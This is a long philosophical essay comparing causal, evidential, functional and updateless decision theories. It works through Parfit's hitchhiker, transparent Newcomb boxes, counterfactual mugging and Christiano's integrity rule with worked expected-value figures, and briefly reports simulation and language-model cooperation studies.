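The smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980, is set in a world where smoking is harmless. Smokers there still get cancer more often, because a lesion both makes people love smoking and tends to give them cancer. An agent who would enjoy smoking doesn't know whether she has the lesion.

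*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* gives numbers for a version of the problem with a gene in place of the lesion. 75% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the gene. 80% of people with the gene get cancer, compared with 20% of people without it. Cancer is worth −100 to the agent, and smoking is worth 5.

An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence about her genes. If she smokes, her chance of cancer is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65%, so her expected utility is −65 + 5 = −60. If she doesn't, her chance is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%, and her expected utility is −26. She therefore gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about something she can't change. A CDT agent smokes, since her chance of cancer is the same either way and smoking adds 5. An FDT agent also smokes, because her genes don't compute or predict her decision and she has no reason to imagine them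 changing with it.

This problem looks a lot like Newcomb's. In both, something already settled determines whether the agent gets what she mainly wants, and she then decides whether to take a small, certain gain. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must treat the two alike, either taking both boxes and smoking or taking one box and not smoking.

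Yudkowsky answered this in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the precursor of FDT. Suppose a CDT agent is offered a binding contract to take only one box, which comes into force before the predictor makes his forecast. She would sign it, because it would make the predictor likely to fill the box. She would refuse a similar contract not to smoke, even if it came into force before any cancer spread, because it would do nothing for her health. So even by CDT's standard, the two problems differ in a way that matters to a choice. The hitchhiker would gladly sign a contract to pay the driver, so her problem resembles the box problem rather than the smoking one.

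She also pays under the earlier timeless decision theory. In Yudkowsky's account, a timeless agent in the city reasons that if her algorithm's output there had been "refuse to pay", she would have died in the desert, so she gives refusing a very low expected value.

The smoking problem is better as an illustration than as evidence against EDT. It requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires, because if she noticed a strong craving, she could already infer that she probably has the lesion, and her choice would give her no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They use other examples to argue against EDT.

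### The two formulas

The two theories share most of their mathematics. A CDT agent chooses the act *a* that gives the highest value of

E[*V* | do(*Act* = *a*), *Obs* = *x*].

An FDT agent chooses the act *a* that gives the highest value of

E[*V* | do(*FDT*(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)].

The symbols have these meanings:

- *a* is one of the available acts, such as paying.
- *V* is the value of the outcome, and E is its expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The vertical bar means "given".
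- *x* is what the agent has observed, and *Obs* = *x* means that she takes that observation as given.
- *Act* stands for her physical act.
- *P* is the set of probabilities she assigns to things, and *G* is a diagram whose arrows show what depends on what. A CDT agent uses both as well, but her diagram has only causal arrows.
- *FDT*(*P*, *G*, *x*) stands for the output of her own decision procedure when it receives those probabilities, that diagram and that observation.
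- do(…) is an operation from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets one item in the diagram to a chosen value, ignores whatever would normally determine that item, and follows the arrows forward to see what else changes. Everything else stays as it was.

The agent can reason about her procedure's output before she knows it, just as people can reason about the sum of 6,288 and 1,048 before they work it out.

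The CDT and FDT formulas differ in what they apply do(…) to and in how they use the observation *x*. A CDT agent applies do(…) to her physical act, so she imagines only the act and its effects changing. An FDT agent applies it to the output of her procedure, so she imagines changes in both her act and any forecast that depends on that output. The CDT agent holds *x* fixed as a fact while she compares acts, whereas in the FDT formula *x* is an input to the procedure and so determines which output the agent is choosing.

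(Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation, but the hitchhiker pays on both versions.)

FDT's formula has weaker foundations than CDT's. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from data, but nobody has an equivalent method for the non-causal arrows that FDT also uses. Nor is there a settled theory of what it means to suppose that a procedure returns a different output from the one it actually returns. The reader can still draw the arrows by hand in the desert story.

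### The hitchhiker at the cash machine

The hitchhiker has arrived, and the driver is waiting for his $1,000. The figures are the same as before, except that arriving safely with her money now counts as zero. She compares two possible outputs of the decision procedure she is running.

1. Suppose the output is "pay". With probability 0.99 the driver foresaw this and took her, and she loses $1,000. With probability 0.01 he misread her and left her to die. The expected value is 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990 − $10,000 = −$10,990.
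2. Suppose the output is "refuse". With probability 0.99 the driver foresaw this and left her to die. With probability 0.01 he misread her, and she got a free ride. The expected value is 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

"Pay" is better by $979,010, so she pays. Being disposed to pay was better by the same amount when she was in the desert. Parfit and other defenders of CDT accept that comparison as a reason to want the disposition, whereas an FDT agent uses it to decide what to do at the cash machine.

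| Theory | What she imagines changing with her choice | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Her act and its effects | −$1,000 | $0 |
| EDT | Whatever her act is evidence about, given that she has arrived | −$1,000 | $0 |
| FDT | Her procedure's output and everything that depends on it | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |

The obvious objection is that she knows she has arrived, so it seems odd to count the 99% chance of having died in the desert. CDT and EDT agents take arrival as given, which is why they compare losing $1,000 with losing nothing.

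An FDT agent uses the same fact to identify what she is deciding. She is choosing what her procedure returns when its input is "I am in the city and the driver wants his money", which is the output the driver was trying to predict. If she supposes that the output is "refuse", she must also suppose that the driver almost certainly predicted a refusal, and so that she almost certainly never reached the city.

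She believes that she is in the city, and she doesn't believe that refusing would send a signal into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the imagined worlds as tools for comparing options, which needn't describe anything she believes. They add that a CDT agent also imagines something odd. When she pictures herself refusing, she assumes the driver still predicted that she would pay, which would mean that an excellent judge of character was wrong this time.

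The FDT agent imagines something somewhat odder than the CDT agent does, because it contradicts what she can see. What the CDT agent imagines does happen to about one refuser in a hundred if the driver is right 99% of the time. Both agents would be imagining something impossible only if the driver were a perfect predictor.

Her reason to pay weakens as the driver gets worse at predicting her choice. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* works through the case where he is 70% accurate, which gives "pay" an expected value of −$300,700 and "refuse" −$700,000. If he were right only half the time, "pay" would be worth −$500,500 and "refuse" −$500,000, so she would keep the money. She pays only if his accuracy is above about 50.025%.

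So FDT doesn't justify keeping promises in general. If the driver rescued everyone he met, or chose whom to rescue by their boots, an FDT agent who cared only about the money would leave him unpaid. FDT also gives the friend at the deathbed no new reason to keep his promise, since the dying man can't tell what his friend will do. In all these cases the other person's trust doesn't depend on the promisor's decision procedure, so FDT and CDT agents make the same comparison.

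The formula also does not specify whose good *V* measures. Paying lowers *V* less for an impartial hitchhiker than for a selfish one, so the impartial hitchhiker should pay even if the driver is slightly less accurate.

FDT resembles Gauthier's view, and Yudkowsky and Soares list his *Assure and Threaten* among the works that explored similar ideas. But an FDT agent doesn't first pick the best disposition and then act as someone with that disposition would. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a theory roughly like this, in which the agent asks how she would do with each of several other decision procedures and then copies the best. They reject it because the driver predicts the procedure she actually has. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine him responding as though her own procedure behaved like the one she was copying, which an FDT agent already does.

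The same reasoning can support a commitment to oneself. Suppose getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to someone and takes a few dozen visits to the gym, each of which she would pay $1,000 to skip. A CDT agent skips today, because going today won't make her go next week. An FDT agent recognizes that she will face the same decision next week. If her procedure returns "skip" now, it will return "skip" then too, and she will never get fit, so she goes. This reasoning works only if the weeks are alike. If she has a cold today or a friend is visiting, today's decision may be a poor guide to next week's.

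### Two transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure as the hitchhiker's case. Seeing that both boxes are full corresponds to arriving in the city, and leaving the $1,000 behind corresponds to paying the driver.

Suppose an FDT agent's procedure, on seeing two full boxes, returns "leave the $1,000". With probability 0.99 she gets $1,000,000. Otherwise the predictor has wrongly left the second box empty, and she takes the $1,000 from the first. Her expected value is $990,010. If the procedure returns "take both", she gets $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,001,000 with probability 0.01, for an expected value of $11,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as in the hitchhiker's case. So she leaves the $1,000, although she can see that the million is hers either way.

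Many people who would pay the driver find this absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that, besides the moral tone of the desert story, the two stories draw attention to different things, since readers picture money left in a box in one and a death in the desert in the other. They conclude that intuitions that depend so much on presentation deserve little trust. That seems right, but it weakens both intuitions equally. Someone who sees that the cases are alike could just as well decide to take both boxes and not pay the driver.

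For an impartial agent, the two cases differ in one way. The driver can spend his $1,000, but money left in a box benefits nobody. She therefore gives up more by leaving the money there than by paying him, but with these figures it is still far too little to change her decision under FDT.

### Three arguments for the theory

Yudkowsky and Soares offer three arguments for leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box, and each applies to paying the driver as well.

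According to the argument from precommitment, CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to leaving the $1,000 if they knew in advance that they would face the predictor. But binding oneself takes foresight and often money, as with the irrevocable bank order in the desert. An FDT agent gets the same result without either, because she acts as she would have bound herself to act.

A defender of CDT can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion, since binding herself to pay would cause the rescue and paying afterwards won't. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a correct theory of choice should recommend its own use, and CDT doesn't. A CDT agent who could rewrite her own decision procedure would stop using CDT where others have yet to predict her choice, but keep using it where they already have. The philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this and see nothing irrational in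 it. Part of the disagreement is over the word "rational", which Yudkowsky and Soares reserve for procedures that the best theory would recommend people keep using.

The argument from the value of information is aimed mainly at EDT. An EDT agent can expect to be worse off for learning something, which economists usually assume is impossible for a rational agent, since she can always ignore what she learns. She takes only the second box when it is opaque, with an expected value of $990,000, but takes both when she can see inside, with an expected value of $11,000. Before the predictor made his forecast, she would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. An FDT agent does $10 better with transparent boxes than with an opaque one, because she can take the $1,000 whenever she sees that the predictor has wrongly left the second box empty. The argument is a serious problem for EDT but not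 for CDT here, because a CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them.

Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on the third argument, that FDT agents end up with more of what they want. They think that even opponents of FDT would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed it, and that it would be strange if loving parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

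Parfit wouldn't find it so strange, since he thinks a false belief about rationality can be useful. The figures also depend on which travellers one compares. Among all the travellers the driver meets, those who would pay do far better on average, but among those he has already brought to the city, the ones who refuse are $1,000 richer. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first comparison shows which theory works, while a CDT agent at the cash machine thinks only the second is relevant to the choice she has left. The arguments from precommitment and the value of information can't settle this, because Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that both depend on the argument about results.

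### Simulated agents and language models

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper tried to settle the matter by simulating agents of different types that played games and reproduced according to their scores. After each generation, the program copied 1% of the agents and removed 1%, with high scorers more likely to be copied and low scorers more likely to be removed. It also changed 0.1% to a randomly chosen type.

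One of his games was the problem with two transparent boxes, which he treats as equivalent to the hitchhiker's problem. He started with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. The boxes were worth 10,000 and 1,000, and the predictor was 99% accurate. FDT agents took over within 100 generations. They also took over when all the agents started out following CDT, so that FDT could enter only by mutation.

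Topper then chose the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, and FDT quickly took over in three runs out of six. His formulas show why it didn't always do so. Leaving the smaller prize is better only when the accuracy exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the same as the hitchhiker's, with the larger prize replacing the rescue and the smaller prize replacing the fare. Below it, FDT agents also take both boxes, so they do no better than the other agents and selection doesn't favor them.

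He also ran a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 agents of three types. Some always cooperated, some always defected, as CDT agents would, and the rest followed FDT. A player got 10 points for defecting when the other cooperated, 7 if both cooperated, 4 if both defected and 1 for cooperating when the other defected. Before each game, each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise, even when it indicated an agent that always cooperated. In the first generation, FDT agents could expect 6.8 points a game, compared with 6.1 for agents that always defected and 3.1 for those that always cooperated, and they came to dominate the population.

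To do better than defectors, FDT agents needed a signal that was right about 65% of the time. At 60% or below, they always cheated and so did no better than defectors. Gauthier's example has the same payoffs on a different scale, but its threshold was 75%. The threshold was lower here partly because some mistakes did no harm. For example, an FDT agent who mistook a defector for an unconditional cooperator cheated him, as it would have done if it had identified him correctly.

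Several of Topper's assumptions favour FDT. The signal shows an agent's type, and defectors can't evolve to fake it, so the simulation leaves out the skilled mimics who were such a problem for Gauthier. FDT agents also assume that others of their type who get the same signal will choose as they do, which is true because Topper programmed them that way. In a third game, where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, FDT agents settled at about 78% of the population. But the CDT agents ignored one another when forecasting the average, and Topper concedes that this gave them a rather shallow model of the game.

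A deeper limitation is that selection depends only on what agents do, whatever their reasons. Gauthier's constrained maximisers would have spread just as fast if they had made the same choices as the FDT agents. The simulation also scores each type over many games, so it measures how useful each disposition is. Parfit could therefore accept every result and still say that the agents who left money in the box acted irrationally.

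Language models offer another kind of test, because two of them may share a decision procedure. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without this information, all but the oldest model cheated essentially every time. With it, six of the nine went from always cheating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change happening by 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini cheated at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%. Versions of Gemini and Claude responded to the score even when it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Kundu and colleagues connect the cooperative reasoning mainly with EDT and mention FDT only in a footnote. Both theories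 recommend cooperating with a close enough copy, so the results can't show which of them, if either, the models were following. The models made no promises to each other, and neither this experiment nor Topper's simulations tested whether people keep their promises.

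## Updateless decision theory and the choice of a policy in advance

At the cash machine, an FDT agent still gives weight to the possibility that she died in the desert, although she can see that she didn't. Someone could accept this idea without treating her decision and the driver's forecast as answers to the same question, and vice versa. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) built a theory of choice around the first idea. Readers on LessWrong, the forum where Dai posted it, came to call the theory updateless decision theory (UDT).

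### Choosing without updating

Most theories of choice have an agent update first and choose second. If she sees a coin land tails, she drops every possibility in which it landed heads, rescales the rest, and then compares her options. Dai leaves out the updating. He asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, which chooses like this:

1. The algorithm receives an input, containing everything the agent remembers and perceives, and has to return an output.
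2. The world is like a large program that runs this algorithm in certain places. One is where the agent acts, and another is inside any predictor who works out accurately what she would do.
3. For each output she could return on this input, she works out how the world would go, in every place that uses the answer.
4. She returns the output with the best expected result. If she is unsure which program the world is, she weights the candidates by the probabilities she began with.

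An updateless agent who sees tails still includes the heads world in her calculation. She can ignore that world only if nothing in it depends on what she would do after seeing tails. That condition usually holds, so she mostly behaves like anyone else.

Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and she scores points for accuracy. The best plan, judged before the first draw, is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls each time. She responds to evidence by following this plan. After one red ball is drawn, she says 4/9, just as she would if she had updated.

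Dai's first version of the theory chose only an output for the input the agent had received. In February 2010 he published a correction, in which the agent chooses a plan covering every input it might receive. Suppose two copies of an agent wake in rooms numbered 1 and 2. Each presses a red or a green button, and they win a prize only if they press different colours. The plan "red in room 1, green in room 2" would win, but a copy that considers only what to do in room 1 has no reason to prefer either button. If both copies choose a whole plan by the same method, they can choose the same one, and each can carry out its part.

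The corrected theory therefore chooses a whole policy, with an act for every possible observation. In the formal statement given by McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the value of a policy *f* is

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*).

Here *E* is a possible history of the world, *U*(*E*) is its value, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability the agent assigns to *E* before receiving any input, supposing she follows *f*. The sum runs over all histories. She finds the policy with the highest total and then does what it prescribes for the input she receives.

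### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which predates Dai's theory by a few months, best illustrates what this involves. An honest and very accurate predictor called Omega tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

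She knew nothing about this before the toss, so she had no chance to commit herself. She will never meet Omega again, and paying will have no other effects.

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent pays, because paying was the better policy before the toss. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *a*, the paying policy is worth ½ × *a* × $10,000 − $50 and the refusing policy is worth ½ × (1 − *a*) × $10,000. Paying is better when *a* is above 0.505, so Omega's predictions need to be only slightly better than chance.

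CDT and EDT agents refuse because they compare losing $100 with losing nothing. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

The hitchhiker's payment is easier to accept than the payment to Omega. When she reaches the cash machine, she has already been rescued, and if she were someone who refuses to pay, she would almost certainly be dead. The agent who pays Omega gets nothing in return, and would be $100 richer if she were someone who refuses. Being someone who pays would have benefited her only if the coin had landed heads.

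Some of the theories on which the hitchhiker should pay therefore don't support paying Omega. The hitchhiker passes Gauthier's test, since she does better by paying than if she had never promised, but someone who owes Omega $100 on a lost bet would fail a similar test. Parfit's three versions of the principle about dispositions also give different verdicts. Version A requires only that being a payer was a good bet beforehand, and it was. But being a payer hasn't in fact made this agent's life go better, so under version B she should keep her money. Updateless reasoning is closest to version A, which implies that the former slave should have refused the coconut and died.

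One reader of Nesov's post offered a more everyday case. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left at $100 each, and you are out when the sellers call. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Most people would repay Bob. As with the hitchhiker, ordinary gratitude may account for much of the intuition that you should, since Bob is a friend who spent $100 for your sake. It also isn't clear that he would have kept the prize from you if he had expected you not to repay him.

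A symmetrical version gives a better argument for paying. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then hands over $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who never pay for the sake of the other outcome always leave with nothing, while people who do always leave with $9,900, so ignoring what one would have done loses money. However, an agent could pay here without caring about the world that didn't happen. She can reason that she would make the same decision after heads as after tails, so paying now makes it true that she would have paid then. That reasoning gives her no reason to pay in Nesov's version, because the $10,000 is already out of reach when she decides.

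An agent might also care about the other world to a limited degree. If she gives a dollar there *w* times the weight of a dollar here, she pays Omega when *w* × $10,000 exceeds $100, which is true for any weight above 1%. If the prize for heads were only $101, she would need a weight above 99%. A fully updateless agent would pay in that case too, for an expected gain of 50 cents.

Being impartial doesn't make paying easier. An agent who wants everyone's life to go well could have done a lot of good with $10,000, but if the coin landed tails, there is nobody in the heads world to help. The case would be different if the heads world also existed, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics imply, but Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the coin lands tails in practically every branch of the universe.

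### What varies and what stays fixed

FDT departs from CDT in two ways, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* offers a way to separate them. An ordinary causal diagram of the desert story would have one node for the driver's forecast and one for the payment. A mechanised diagram adds a second node for each, representing the rule that determines it. The rule behind the payment is the hitchhiker's policy, and the driver's forecast depends on that policy, not on the physical act of paying, which comes later.

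Decision theories differ partly in how the agent uses this diagram when she considers an option. In evidential theory, she treats the option as evidence about the world. In causal theory, she traces its physical effects, and in functional theory, she traces its logical connections as well.

The other question is whether she holds her observations fixed while she compares options. An updateful theory evaluates acts given what she has seen, while an updateless theory evaluates policies without taking her observations as given. The two answers are independent, so there are six possible theories.

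| Theory | Holds observations fixed? | Two transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Yes | Take both | Cheat |
| EDT | Yes | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateful FDT | Yes | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | No | Leave the $1,000 | Cheat |
| Updateless EDT | No | Leave the $1,000 | Cooperate |
| FDT | No | Leave the $1,000 | Cooperate |

The column for the transparent boxes also shows which agents pay the driver. Agents following any of the three updateless theories pay, and those following any of the three updateful theories refuse, however the theory treats dependence. Logical connections matter only in the last column, where a copy's choice follows from the same code as the agent's but isn't a physical effect of the agent's policy.

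A defender of promise-keeping therefore doesn't have to argue for logical causation, because an agent can have a reason to pay the driver if she evaluates policies without treating her arrival as settled. The mechanised-graphs paper suggests that updateless EDT, which needs only ordinary correlations, is probably an adequate substitute for FDT outside a few disputed cases such as the smoking lesion. A follower of ordinary CDT will still object that the hitchhiker can't now choose what her policy was in the desert. Updateless CDT has her choose as if she could, which doesn't answer the objection.

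Both parts of the updateless step are necessary. Suppose an agent evaluates policies but still takes it as given that both boxes are full. Then no policy she considers can change the prediction. The policies differ only in whether she gets the extra $1,000, so she takes it.

(The predictor also has to forecast the right thing. If he forecasts simply what she will do, she can make him wrong every time by leaving the $1,000 only when the other box is empty. If he forecasts what she would do on seeing two full boxes, no policy can trip him up in this way. Omega's forecast is of this kind, since it concerns what she would do on tails.)

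Dai seems to have intended UDT as an evidential theory, but the paper classes it as functional because it appears to rely on the same kind of dependence as FDT.

Timeless decision theory fits none of the rows exactly. A timeless agent reconsiders whatever depends on her output and takes everything else as given. Her arrival in the city depends on her output through the driver's forecast, so she pays him. The coin toss doesn't depend on her output, so once she sees tails, she treats it as settled and refuses to pay Omega. An FDT agent pays Omega if the probabilities in her formula are the ones she had before she learned how the coin landed. If she has already updated them on the result, she refuses.

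*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) is mostly about the first question. It uses systems of equations from statistics to define EDT and CDT, and separates what an agent believes about the world from how the world is. Sjölander complains that writers often claim one theory does better than another without saying what that means. He proposes comparing the results that would follow if each theory were enforced on a whole population, perhaps through education. By that standard, and under certain assumptions, the best theory is a new one he calls personal decision theory, in which each agent chooses the act that she estimates would get her the most.

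Stating a measure is clearly better than leaving it vague. But scoring a theory by how well a population would do after adopting it has the same limitation as Topper's simulations, since Parfit could accept the result and still deny that the theory is true.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

A closely related idea in academic philosophy, which doesn't mention algorithms, came out of a debate about cases like this one from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. The first piece is worth ½ to her, the next ¼, and so on, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. One more piece can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she does better by accepting at each offer. She therefore accepts every piece, gaining 1 from the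 whole apple and losing 10. If she could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have had nearly all of the apple without the loss.

Arntzenius and his colleagues concluded that Eve's trouble comes from being unable to bind herself, and that it is no mark against the theory she follows. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that this amounts to saying she would be fine in a different situation. There are other rules that would serve her well in the situation she is in, and he constructs one. His "cohesive" decision theory tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. It scores each strategy *s*, which covers every decision she might ever face, as

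CoEU(*s*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *s*) × *iu*(*w*),

where *w* is a way the world might go, *ic* is her initial degree of belief in it on the supposition that she follows *s*, and *iu* is the value she initially gives it. She then performs the act that the best strategy picks out for her present circumstances.

Apart from the notation, this is almost the same calculation as in UDT. It has an evidential and a causal version, which match two of the updateless rows in the table. Meacham stresses that the agent needn't have made a plan or a resolution beforehand, as she must for McClennen or Bratman. She also doesn't need unusual willpower. The theory prescribes acts, as CDT does, and an agent can start following it at the cash machine.

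Meacham also mentions an awkward case for cohesive decision theory, in which a woman with a drinking problem enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but thinks she will probably drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory tells her to go. Similar reasoning would tell a weak-willed person to make a promise she expects to break, because making it and keeping it is the best policy. That is poor advice for her, and worse for whoever relies on the promise. An agent should probably leave out policies that she has good reason to think she won't follow, but then a CDT agent in the desert could leave out paying for the same reason.

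### When a causal agent would change herself

Someone who follows CDT can get some of the benefits of choosing a policy in advance by rewriting how she makes decisions but, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe, she would do so only for predictions that others have yet to make. If she did this on a Monday, she would pay drivers who read her face from then on, but she would still refuse to pay a driver who had written down his prediction the year before.

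Meacham describes an extreme version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes his forecast before the agent is born. A CDT agent cannot commit herself early enough to affect the forecast, so she takes both boxes and gets only $1,000, even if she is able to make binding commitments.

A CDT agent would bind herself to leaving the $1,000 only before the prediction. An EDT agent would still do so afterward, until she sees into the boxes, because binding herself would be good news about what they contain. An updateless agent has no such deadline. She acts as she would have bound herself to act, even if she first thinks about it when Omega asks her for money.

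A CDT agent who improves herself therefore becomes trustworthy only towards people who formed their view of her after a certain date, so she still differs from an FDT agent. Some defenders of CDT see nothing irrational in this, but it is strange to treat two drivers differently when both saved her life on the same terms.

### The great commitment

A more modest approach leads to the same behaviour. Nearly everyone agrees that it can be useful to bind oneself in advance. A person could therefore commit now to act, from now on, in whatever way it would have been good to have committed to earlier. Some call this the "great commitment". If she later finds herself at the cash machine, she pays out of loyalty to her past self. She can agree with Parfit that keeping the money would be the rational choice, and she needn't think that paying affects what happened in the desert.

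On this reading, updatelessness describes the commitment a rational person would make, rather than a theory of rational choice, and the mathematics of UDT helps to work out what that commitment covers. Much of the dispute with Parfit then disappears, because he objected to calling the later act rational. The reading also offers an answer to the problem of predictions made before the commitment, which is that hardly anyone has been studied closely enough by then for such a prediction to matter. That seems right about people, though it may not hold for a program whose code others read before it first ran.

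The difficult case is an agent who never made the commitment and first hears of it when Omega asks for her $100. Committing now could help her in later dealings, but she would do better still to exempt this one. She has no past promise to honour and, by her present reckoning, no reason to pay. A promise that someone would have made doesn't usually bind her, so a defender can't just reply that she would have committed if she had thought of it. If this hypothetical promise does bind her, the reason must be something other than loyalty. Under both UDT and Meacham's theory, she should pay, so both need an argument here that the modest reading can do without.

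Kavka's toxin puzzle is a problem even for an agent who tries to commit in time. If she believes that paying will be irrational when the time comes, and expects to be thinking clearly then, it is hard to see how she can sincerely intend to pay. People do sometimes get up early because they told themselves to the night before, so some commitments of this kind clearly work. It is a psychological question whether one could hold when keeping it means certain death, as in MacAskill's Bomb case. An agent who accepts UDT avoids the puzzle because she thinks she will have sufficient reason to pay when the time comes.

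### Which earlier standpoint counts

On all of these views, the agent should do what looked best beforehand, so each view needs to specify a time. Nesov's figure of $4,950 is calculated for someone who knows about Omega's offer but not how the coin landed. If she also knows that it landed tails, refusing is better. If she judges from a time before she had heard of Omega, the answer depends on what else she thought might happen to her.

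Readers of Nesov's post illustrated this with a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose she expects, at the earlier standpoint, to meet exactly one of them, No-mega with probability *p* and Omega with probability 1 − *p*. The paying policy is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and the refusing policy $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33.

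An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega because Omega has turned up, since that would be updating on an observation. She may have thought all along that Omega was far more likely than No-mega. If she didn't, an updateless theory has to base what she does now on that earlier opinion.

Meacham considers several candidates for the initial beliefs in his formula. They could be the first beliefs the agent ever had, but it seems arbitrary to let an infant's opinions govern an adult. He finds it more attractive to use the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a single correct set, and if there isn't, two people with the same evidence and aims could rightly answer Omega differently. Meacham also mentions the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation. A commenter on Dai's post proposes the standpoint of whoever designed the agent,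 which suits a machine better than a person.

A further question is how an agent should treat her own ignorance of mathematics. Suppose that Omega used the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks her for $100 because the digit is odd. Before she looked it up, she would have thought odd and even equally likely. But the digit could never have been different, and a perfect reasoner would know it without any evidence. If she should decide from the perfect reasoner's standpoint, she should refuse, but if she should decide from her own standpoint before she looked up the digit, she should pay. Dai's theory relies on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to supply these probabilities, and he lists the problem as open.

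The hitchhiker's payment is much less sensitive to all this. Suppose that, from some earlier standpoint, her chance of ever being stranded with such a driver was one in a million. The policy of paying was then worth about 98 cents more to her than the policy of refusing, because her advantage of $979,010 shrinks in proportion to the chance, though it never becomes negative. Refusing would have been the better policy only if she had expected someone to reward her for being the kind of person who cheats her rescuer, and had expected it strongly enough to outweigh the rescue. A gang might recruit that way, but most people who try to judge her character will be deciding whether to trust her.

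## Christiano's rule of deciding as if others knew your choice

An updateless agent compares policies for every situation she might have met. Nobody can do that before an ordinary decision, such as whether to help a friend move house. The computer scientist Paul Christiano has proposed a much simpler rule for people who judge acts by their outcomes and want others to be able to trust them.

Christiano (2013), in *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism*, described an early version, a theory that recommends whichever act would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. Suppose a man is deciding whether to confide in a friend who follows this theory. If it recommended betraying his confidence, he wouldn't confide in her, so it recommends being trustworthy. Christiano argues that the theory can't defeat itself, because any other recommendation would by definition have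 had worse consequences.

This protects trust only when other people respond to what the theory recommends. If a man doesn't know how the theory's followers behave, its recommendation won't affect whether he confides in a friend who follows it. The recommendation with the best consequences may then be to betray him. Christiano's later version avoids this problem by having the agent suppose that everyone knows what sort of person she is.

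### A promise and a secret

In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano (2016) reasons as an ordinary consequentialist, except that when he considers an option, he pretends that choosing it makes everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is thinking of breaking a promise, he counts the harm from the other person having known that he would break it under these conditions.

Suppose Maya borrowed Tom's van last month and promised to help him move house in return. On the day of the move, she thinks of something else to do that is worth 10 units of good. If she stays away, Tom has to hire movers at the last minute, which does 6 units of harm. By an ordinary calculation, staying away is better by 4 units. But Tom wouldn't have lent her the van if he had known she would let him down for something slightly better, and the loan did 30 units of good. Under the rule, she subtracts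 those 30 units from the value of staying away, so she goes to help.

Maya's choice depends on the circumstances. If her mother goes into hospital that morning, being with her might be worth 60. Tom would have lent the van even if he had known that Maya would miss the move for that reason, so she has nothing to subtract from the 60 and goes to the hospital.

Secrets work the same way. Rosa told Maya she wanted to leave her job, and Maya introduced her to a new employer, which did 20 units of good. Maya could now tip off a friend who would like Rosa's old job. This would do the friend 5 units of good and Rosa 2 units of harm. If Rosa had known Maya would pass the news on, she would have kept it to herself, and Maya could not have helped her.

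| | Skip the move for a better Saturday | Skip it for the hospital | Pass on Rosa's secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain now | 10 | 60 | 5 |
| Harm now | −6 | −6 | −2 |
| Ordinary total | 4 | 54 | 3 |
| Loss if the other person had known | −30 | 0 | −20 |
| Total under the rule | −26 | 54 | −17 |

(Keeping faith counts as zero in each column.)

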